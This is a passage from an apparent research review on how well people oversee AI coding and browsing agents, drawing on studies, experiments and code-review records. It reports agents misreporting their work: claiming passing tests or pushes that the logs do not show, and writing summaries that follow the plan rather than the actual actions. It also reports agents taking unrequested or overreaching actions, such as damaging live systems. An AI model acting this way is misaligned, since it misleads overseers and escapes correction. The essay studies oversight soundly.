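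Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, in which a second model checks each action. It used sessions between May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to local files, 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

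These are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each mode. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious unintended harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison appeared in an announcement that argued for making auto mode the default.

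Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no person reviewed. Under manual approval, a command covered by a broad standing rule runs without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the command to the second model. Part of the difference may therefore be between an automated check and no check. The figures are good evidence that manual approval, as people configure and use it, leaves room for serious harm, but they are weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they read.

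### What reviewers get to read

A person who doesn't read the agent's steps usually relies on its final report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the work these reports cover, using an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They split each report into separate claims, such as "I updated the handler", and matched each claim to an action in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

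That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all 40 files", so such a report could cover at most 7% of the actions. Reviewers also don't need to know about every file the agent opened. In the billing job, a report could leave out all 90 reading steps with little loss, but a report that mentioned 199 steps and left out only the price column would miss the step that mattered.

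Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Length limits this measure in much the same way, since listing four correct actions out of 59 scores 0.13. A more informative result is that reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A thin report is therefore normal, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about whether something went wrong.

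It would be more important to know whether the claims in the reports were true, but the attempt to measure this failed. A model judged whether the log supported each claim and rejected 35% of them. As one check on the method, a human coder judged 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The two agreed on 56%, with a kappa of only 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model accepted 67% of the sampled claims and the human coder 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report the failure and draw no conclusion from the 35%. The human figure isn't a usable estimate either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all reports.

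In one case, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a check of what had changed. A developer who read only the agent's report would have believed that the work had been verified.

The order of events in an agent's report also resembled the log when the agent followed its plan closely, but tended to resemble the plan more than the log when the agent departed from it. On average, agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had announced. This is a problem for developers who approve a plan and later read the summary, because the two can agree while both differ from what the agent did. The measure is coarse, with only about four claims per report, but the pattern held after adjusting for the length of the plan,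 report and log.

The full trace contains more, some of which might help a reviewer. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs from research benchmarks. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of runs the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure. In most of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. A person reading along might have acted on it, but unlike the annotating model, they wouldn't have known that the run would fail.

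### How developers decide what to check

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and worked through a plan with it. They seldom watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning along the way. They usually noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Some also found that correcting an agent halfway rarely got it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Catching an error early is less useful if the correction is likely to fail.

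Developers read the finished work more closely when a mistake would be more serious. One developer approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and many skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd.

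A few of the interviews plainly show developers unable to judge an agent's work. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This would count as complete human involvement in a record of use. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents do not make the same mistake.

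These interviews offer limited evidence about complex tasks because the developers mostly gave agents small pieces of work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why the developers saw little need to watch the agents. Twelve of the 17 interviewees also worked for the same technology company as the researchers.

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at requests they did not expect (64%). About a third said they had become less careful over time. When asked about oversight in general, 70% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32% said they relaxed once the agent had performed reliably.

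Some interviewees said they review complex tasks more carefully, which need not conflict with Anthropic's figures. A developer who spends ten minutes reviewing a simple task and an hour reviewing a complex one is taking more care over the complex one, but if it has 20 times as many steps, each step gets less than a third as much time.

In the interviews, two practitioners who had no trouble understanding the requests also raised time pressure. One had three hours to deliver a piece of work and described having the agent generate the code, then testing and shipping it without reading any of it. The other objected that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

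People's statements about risk don't always match the habits they report. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. People in riskier jobs may well take less care overall and still take more care over their riskier tasks, as Salerno and colleagues heard in interviews.

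Careful review of an agent's code also doesn't carry over to careful review of its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. The careful reviewers may see the code as the thing to check and the approval prompts as interruptions. That is reasonable for most steps, but checking the code won't reveal actions that never show up in it, such as reading a file of passwords.

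Anthropic does not list inability to judge among its explanations, but developers often mention it. In the same survey, 55% said that large changes or changes across several files were difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 mostly very experienced programmers, whose most common concern, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 of them wanted fewer interruptions, preferring the agent to check in at major milestones, even though they expected to miss things. These answers make inability a likely part of the explanation, but they don't measure how many errors people miss.

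### Agents that stop every few steps

Most of this evidence concerns programmers who supervise their own agents. Companies that build agents for others often make different choices. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about agents in regular use or pilot programmes and interviewed the teams behind 20 of them. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

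In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the order of the agent's steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Teams said they limited the number of steps partly because of the problem's complexity. Errors grew with complexity, especially where an agent had to combine different kinds of data, so teams often added a human check.

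So in these organisations, complexity tends to bring more review. They design the review once, for every user, and can assign it to staff whose job includes checking the agent's work. A developer with a deadline, by contrast, uses an agent to save time, and each minute of review reduces the time saved. There is probably also a selection effect, since a company that cannot find a way to check an agent's work may never deploy it. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and agents have since become capable of much longer runs.

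Their results and Anthropic's can both be accurate, because theirs count agents and Anthropic's count tool calls. If 100 agents each do one task, and 68 of them stop for a person after 5 steps while the other 32 run unattended for 200 steps, most of the agents are closely supervised, but the unattended ones take 95% of the steps.

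## Controlled experiments on people supervising agents

Experiments can measure how many errors people miss, which none of these records shows. Most so far have been small, and the share of errors people catch varies widely between them.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

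The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The model that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model did equally well throughout.

A tester who read the prompt should have seen the danger, so the result mostly measures inattention rather than inability to judge. The drop in rejections from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce. But testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Without the drop, they would have rejected 17% overall instead of 13.6%, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the misses. Many testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, or seen little reason to protect an environment that held none of their own work, and taking a break would not change either.

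Fatigue may not explain all of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the choice wasn't random, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have gone through more of them by the time the dangerous one appeared.

In Anthropic's counts, testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the model blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). The danger was probably more obvious in some commands than in others, and people did worst on the ones the model missed, where a second check would have helped most. Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with the model alone to just 89.6%.

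Developers with their own data at stake may well read more carefully than hired testers. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this test, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic published the result in its announcement arguing for auto mode, though it also advised users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Real prompts can also be harder to judge because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, they don't show what a command will do to the user's files.

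### What the prompt tells the reviewer

People do much better when supervising is their only job and the prompts use plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones.

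Some of the approvals were arguably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

Yan also tested whether fewer prompts help. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Most of the prompts these people saw deserved a refusal, yet they blocked 54%, slightly fewer than the first group. The difference could easily be chance, and 18 short prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Still, filtering out harmless prompts didn't make people noticeably better at judging the rest.

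A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate for the seven actions was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Some of its members joined later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

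Sometimes the prompt itself makes good judgement impossible. Hossain and colleagues compared the ordinary prompt from their experiment with three fuller versions, each shown to a different group of 20 people:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 10% |
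| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24% | 14% |

Twelve decisions per person are too few for fatigue to explain these errors. The fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 33% suggests that many people who saw the short prompt lacked information they could have used. The further fall to 24% is less certain, because the plausible range after adjustment runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

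Even when they had all the facts, people approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests. They may have failed to connect the relevant steps, or they may not have tried very hard because they were unpaid.

### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether programmers notice errors in an agent's finished code. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants learned how their first three solutions had done before starting the last three.

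They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. (The outcome of one task is missing.)

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as running the code, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight means finding and fixing the defect.

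Participants were poor judges of their own oversight. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results hardly changed this. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. But these ratings were only useful for comparing one person's tasks. People who generally rated themselves as thorough were not measurably more thorough than others.

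Participants' checking was also a misleading sign of effective oversight. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of the checks missed errors. In one task, the function had to total members' charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled payments, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a cancelled payment was sensible, but it would not reveal the error because the code handled those payments correctly. To find the error, a participant needed to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero.

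The 43 failures broke down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows (34 tasks), participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In the last three rows (14 tasks), participants looked for specific problems and still failed, which suggests inability. The other 29 tasks are ambiguous, because someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may be saving effort or may not know what else to ask.

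Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This suggests that inability to judge the code was part of the problem, because inattention alone should not depend on programming skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that regular users may learn when an agent tends to get stuck without getting better at judging its code.

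The improvement in the second round, however, can't be due to much greater programming skill, since both rounds took place in the same session. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks addressed the requirements. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they also recognised it more often, in 19 of 20 tasks compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. One participant said that a failure in the first round had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice with this kind of task may also have helped in the second round, but some of the first-round failures probably came from too little suspicion, and few people reviewing an agent's code at work expect a trap.

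Dissanayake and colleagues also found that when the silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). This could mean that a failure makes people vigilant and a single success makes them relax again.

Fading vigilance doesn't quite explain the drop to 9%. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure, and detection should have returned to roughly that level if their extra vigilance had simply worn off. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so chance probably explains part of the drop, as Dissanayake and colleagues also caution.

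The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, spending an average of 6.1 minutes on the task. Only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking, although participants spent 8.7 minutes on that task. They were highly confident in both tasks. This matches the pattern in the review-time model, in which people can spend longer on harder work and still find fewer of its errors.

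Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer helps people find one. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Cursor movement, eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable sign of success. A company that tracks reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

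### Errors in long traces

Participants in that study had one short function to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where the reviewer checks a long trace from an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first experiment, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held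 only two.

Participants sometimes failed to intervene even after noticing a problem. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

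The third study compared the usual trace with a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with each version, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged correctly 73% of the time with the usual trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the usual trace.

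The reported averages imply that participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with the usual trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because they wrongly rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the usual trace.

Participants were also more confident in their mistakes with the new interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the usual trace. Users of the new interface were less confident about the errors they found (4.2) than about those they missed. The size of these effects is very uncertain. A likely reason for the false confidence is that the researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement.

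Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They also had trouble judging what the agent had left out. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The conditions were favourable for review, since participants had a few minutes for each answer and could use a browser freely. Many redid the task themselves, which several said they would not do in everyday life.

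### Supervising an agent as it works

A person who watches an agent live can stop it before it does harm. Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users replace approval with monitoring relies on those users noticing when to stop the agent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more than how well they corrected one they could see. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stepping in did not improve as much. In the formula from the first section, plan-based strategies mainly reduced *p*, the chance of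 an error, and did less to raise *d*, the chance that a person recognises it.

Interviews suggested that people needed to recognise when their judgement was required, as well as have the right controls. A stop button, for example, does little to help someone who sees only an ordinary web page.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 kinds of manipulative web design that are made to look harmless, such as boxes ticked in advance. Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped, but it was mentally demanding, and supervisors sometimes focused so narrowly on one part of the screen that they missed others. People working alone also fell for the designs, often out of habit, so a supervisor may share some of the agent's weaknesses.

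### Inattention and inability

A comparison of these experiments gives some idea of why people miss errors:

| Experiment | How common errors were | Errors caught | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% | People didn't read the prompt or didn't act on it |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% of actions | 60% | Some unrequested actions looked useful |
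| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 50% of requests | 45% | The prompt left out the relevant facts |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 50% of requests | 68% | People had to connect separate steps |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in 33% of tasks | 39% | People ran tests that could not reveal the defect |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 50% of answers | 54% | Errors sat inside a process that looked reasonable |

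Only Anthropic's test combined rare errors, long runs of prompts and a danger that was plain to read. It shows that inattention can cause oversight to fail even when the judgement is easy. The other experiments largely removed fatigue and rarity, yet people still missed between 32% and 61% of the errors. People therefore also miss errors because they have poor information or are unable to judge the work, and more breaks or fewer prompts would not fix these problems.

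We can't tell from these results which cause is larger, because the tasks were so different. In real use, limited attention and poor judgement can compound. Suppose a developer properly reads 14% of prompts and recognises 45% of the dangerous requests among those. If attention and judgement are independent, the developer catches about 6% of all dangerous requests. Fixing attention alone would raise this to 45%, and fixing judgement alone would raise it to 14%.

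No experiment on agents seems to have tested whether complexity itself weakens oversight, which would require varying how hard the steps are to judge while keeping their number the same. The closest is a study by Hossain and colleagues. Among people with the full log, 36% approved requests whose danger depended on earlier steps, and 25% approved those whose danger was visible in the request. But the groups of requests were small, and the length of the workflow varied too. One subgroup of requests, whose danger depended on a link across several steps, had an approval rate of only 23%, so more connections did not reliably make a danger harder to see.

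Older experiments did vary task difficulty, but people judged single AI suggestions rather than a series of actions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people accepted more wrong predictions as tasks became harder. Explanations reduced this overreliance when tasks were hard, because they made the answer easier to check, but not when tasks were easy. The proposed reason is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as in the review-time model. If so, people might be able to find the errors on hard tasks but choose not to spend the effort.

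In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data accepted more irrelevant suggestions on a hard task (3.0% of the suggestions they accepted) than on an easy one (1.5%). The AI was also less accurate on the hard task, so there were more bad suggestions to accept.

In a survey experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers who read about more complex tasks rated human oversight as more important, by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The rating was already 4.3 for simple tasks, which left little room for it to rise. The survey did not measure whether the managers would catch more errors.

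To test directly whether oversight weakens as tasks get harder to judge, researchers could give reviewers 20-step traces, each with one planted error, and vary only how much knowledge it takes to recognise the error. To separate fatigue from inability, they would show the traces to some reviewers at the start of a session and to others after an hour of routine approvals. Paying a further group for each error they find would help show whether the other reviewers were unable to find the hard errors or had decided that looking was not worth the effort.

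## Code review: size, fatigue and the arrival of coding agents

Programmers were reviewing complex code they hadn't written long before agents wrote any. In the 1970s, software teams did this in formal inspection meetings where each person had an assigned role. Reviewers now usually read changes on their own, in software that records which lines changed, who commented on them and what the author did in response. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) reports that more than 50,000 Microsoft employees worked this way by January 2015.

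These records make code review the best-measured case of people judging other people's complex work. The experiments on agents involved a few dozen people or a few short tasks, whereas the review records cover millions of comments on real changes, which ranged from one line to thousands of lines. Later bug fixes also show some of what reviewers missed.

However, review records, like the records of deployed agents, rarely give a detection rate. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper from Microsoft, reported that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect. The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, on Entropic Thoughts, objects that this figure does not measure the detection rate. If a reviewer finds the only defect in a change and also makes six comments about naming, 14% of the comments concern a defect, but the detection rate is 100%.

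### Large changes and fast reviews

Reviewers often hear that they should read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, for at most an hour or so. This advice comes from a study of Cisco's MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers used SmartBear's software to review every change to the product. SmartBear analysed the 2,500 reviews and summarised the results in the CM Crossroads article *largest case study code reviews ever*.

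The main measure was defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. It fell sharply in changes of more than 200 lines and was lower when reviewers read faster. SmartBear concluded that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all. The one-hour limit is the time it takes to read 400 lines at 400 lines an hour, though SmartBear adds that concentration generally starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes.

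If the billing job from the first section changed 4,000 lines, following this advice would take about ten hours of review over ten sittings. Few developers will spend that long checking something an agent produced in an hour.

The Cisco results are correlations, published by the company that sold the review software. Nobody assigned developers to submit large or small changes, and large changes may contain fewer defects per line anyway, for example when a programmer renames something in 50 files. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, read the full chapter behind the summary and found further limits. SmartBear counted defects in only 300 of the reviews, and reviewers found none in 61% of those. No control group reviewed the same software in a different way.

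The chapter also reported that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, however large the change. Conley found this hard to believe, since the rate ought to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience. Suppose reviewers do find 15 defects an hour and spend an hour on every change. They will find 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, but only 15 per 1,000 lines in a 1,000-line change. The number per line falls because the same hour covers five times as many lines, not because reviewers are worse at judging the larger change. If the hourly rate really is constant, the Cisco data are better evidence that people don't give large changes enough time than that large changes are beyond their ability.

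Another result is relevant to the summaries that agents write. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and reviewers found almost no defects in that code. Authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author described. SmartBear looked through 300 annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising questions about other code, and settled on the first explanation. Conley thought the second more likely and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the study did not report.

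The disagreement matters more with agents, because an agent can fluently explain every change without rechecking its work. Reviewers would then get the notes without the benefit of an author's second look.

### File order and familiarity

The clearest experimental evidence concerns the order in which reviewers see files. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's position has little to do with how hard it is to judge. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) began by analysing comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top received more comments than those further down, even after adjustment for factors such as the number of lines added.

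They then ran an experiment in which participants reviewed the same defects with the defective files in different positions. The odds of finding one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers found it in the first file, 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other type. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes the result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be found, which would be a slightly smaller effect (50% in the first file and 30% in the last). It also omits the type of defect that position did not affect.

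The code was the same in both positions, so the difference must come from how people spread their attention or effort. A developer who reviews the billing job's 40 files in order might catch the rounding error in the second file but miss it in the thirty-eighth. Inability to judge the code can't explain that difference, although it may explain why many reviewers would miss the error in either place.

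A reviewer's knowledge of the code matters too. Bosu and colleagues studied 1.5 million comments on 190,050 reviews from five Microsoft projects. They trained a classifier to recognise comments that a change's author would find useful, mostly by checking whether the author then changed the code beside the comment. It classified about 65% of comments as useful, and that share fell as changes included more files.

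The share of useful comments rose with the reviewer's experience of the file. Between 32% and 37% of comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had reviewed it before. The share kept rising until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70% to 80%.

These are also correlations, and a useful comment need not identify a defect. Most of the comments had nothing to do with whether the code worked. The classifier counted questions asked only to understand the code as not useful, so some of the gap reflects newcomers asking more questions. But someone who has to ask what a file does will also find it hard to notice that it does the wrong thing, so familiarity is plausibly part of a reviewer's ability.

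### Who reviews agents' pull requests

The first large records of agents' pull requests seem to show little human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found no recorded review for 61%.

They also compared agent-written and human-written requests within the same repositories, the shared folders that hold each project's code. There, agent-written requests went unreviewed slightly less often than human ones. Subtracting these repositories from the total shows where the 61% comes from:

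| | Human-written, shared repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Agent-written, other repositories | All agent-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 5,574 | 9,616 | 23,980 | 33,596 |
| No recorded review | 35% | 29% | 74% | 61% |
| Some human participation | 31% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| Reviewed by people only (share of reviewed) | 25% | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The high overall figure of 61% comes from repositories where the dataset had no human-written requests for comparison. Duma and colleagues don't explain why these projects differ. Many may belong to one person who runs the agent and merges its work, and who would also merge their own code without review. The 61% therefore reflects where people used agents at least as much as how they treat agents' work. In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' requests about as often as human ones.

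People took part equally often in agent-written and human-written requests, but they did different things. About 26% of their comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written requests. Excluding these and other automated commands leaves 43 human comments per 100 agent-written requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. The remaining comments still include remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me". People therefore seem to have evaluated agents' code less.

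The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes, and it counts a request as unreviewed if someone read it carefully but approved it without comment. People may also have reviewed some of the code before the request existed. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that people merged 28% of an almost identical set of 33,707 requests within a minute. The typical instant merge changed 68 lines, which would take about eight minutes to read at 500 lines an hour, so whoever merged it had either seen the code already or never read it.

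Nearly all of these instant merges came from OpenAI's Codex. People merged 43% of its pull requests instantly, compared with 3% or less for Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot. A gap that large probably reflects how people used the products more than how far they trusted them. Codex users may have inspected the change inside Codex and opened the pull request only once they were satisfied. Because Codex wrote about two-thirds of all the requests, its users' habits dominate any average over this dataset, probably including the 61%.

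The instant merges were also smaller than other requests, and only 7% of them touched critical configuration files, against 18% of the others. Across the dataset, larger changes attracted more reviews and comments, with a correlation of about 0.6. People seem to have skipped review mainly where it mattered least, which is where the review-time model implies they should. This is consistent with the Cisco results, because a larger change can attract more comments and still get less attention per line. But it is evidence against the simple claim that people leave complex changes unreviewed.

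### Opposite findings from similar records

The 61% may also be out of date, because the dataset dates from the summer of 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full histories of projects from a different dataset. Among agent-written requests that people merged, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written requests.

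Yu and colleagues, whose work Agarwal and colleagues discuss, found the opposite trend. Over time, individual reviewers approved more of agents' requests and commented less. Both findings could be right, since one measures whether anyone reviewed a request and the other how much each reviewer did. If a project started requiring a person to approve every request, but that person read less and less, the share of requests without review would fall while the quality of review declined.

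The same dataset can show that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones, or less, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues collected, that developer was the only person to examine 40% of agent-written requests, compared with an equivalent figure of 22% for human-written ones. If the developer in the billing example reads and approves the agent's pull request, that could count as an independent check, because the agent wrote the code. It could also count as an author approving their own work, because the developer chose the task and gave the instructions.

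The first definition fits if the main worry is the agent's carelessness. The second is better for finding mistakes in the instructions, which the developer is likely to miss. In the billing job, a developer who didn't know about four-decimal prices when writing the instructions won't know about them when reviewing the result.

Agarwal and colleagues also note that many published studies use the same dataset as Duma and colleagues but reach opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes are larger than people's, whether projects accept them more readily and how much review they get. The results depend on which agents and repositories the researchers include and which cut-offs they use. The uneven share of Codex requests shows how easily these choices can change the results.

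In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, Zhong and colleagues found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, or that the code needed more correction.

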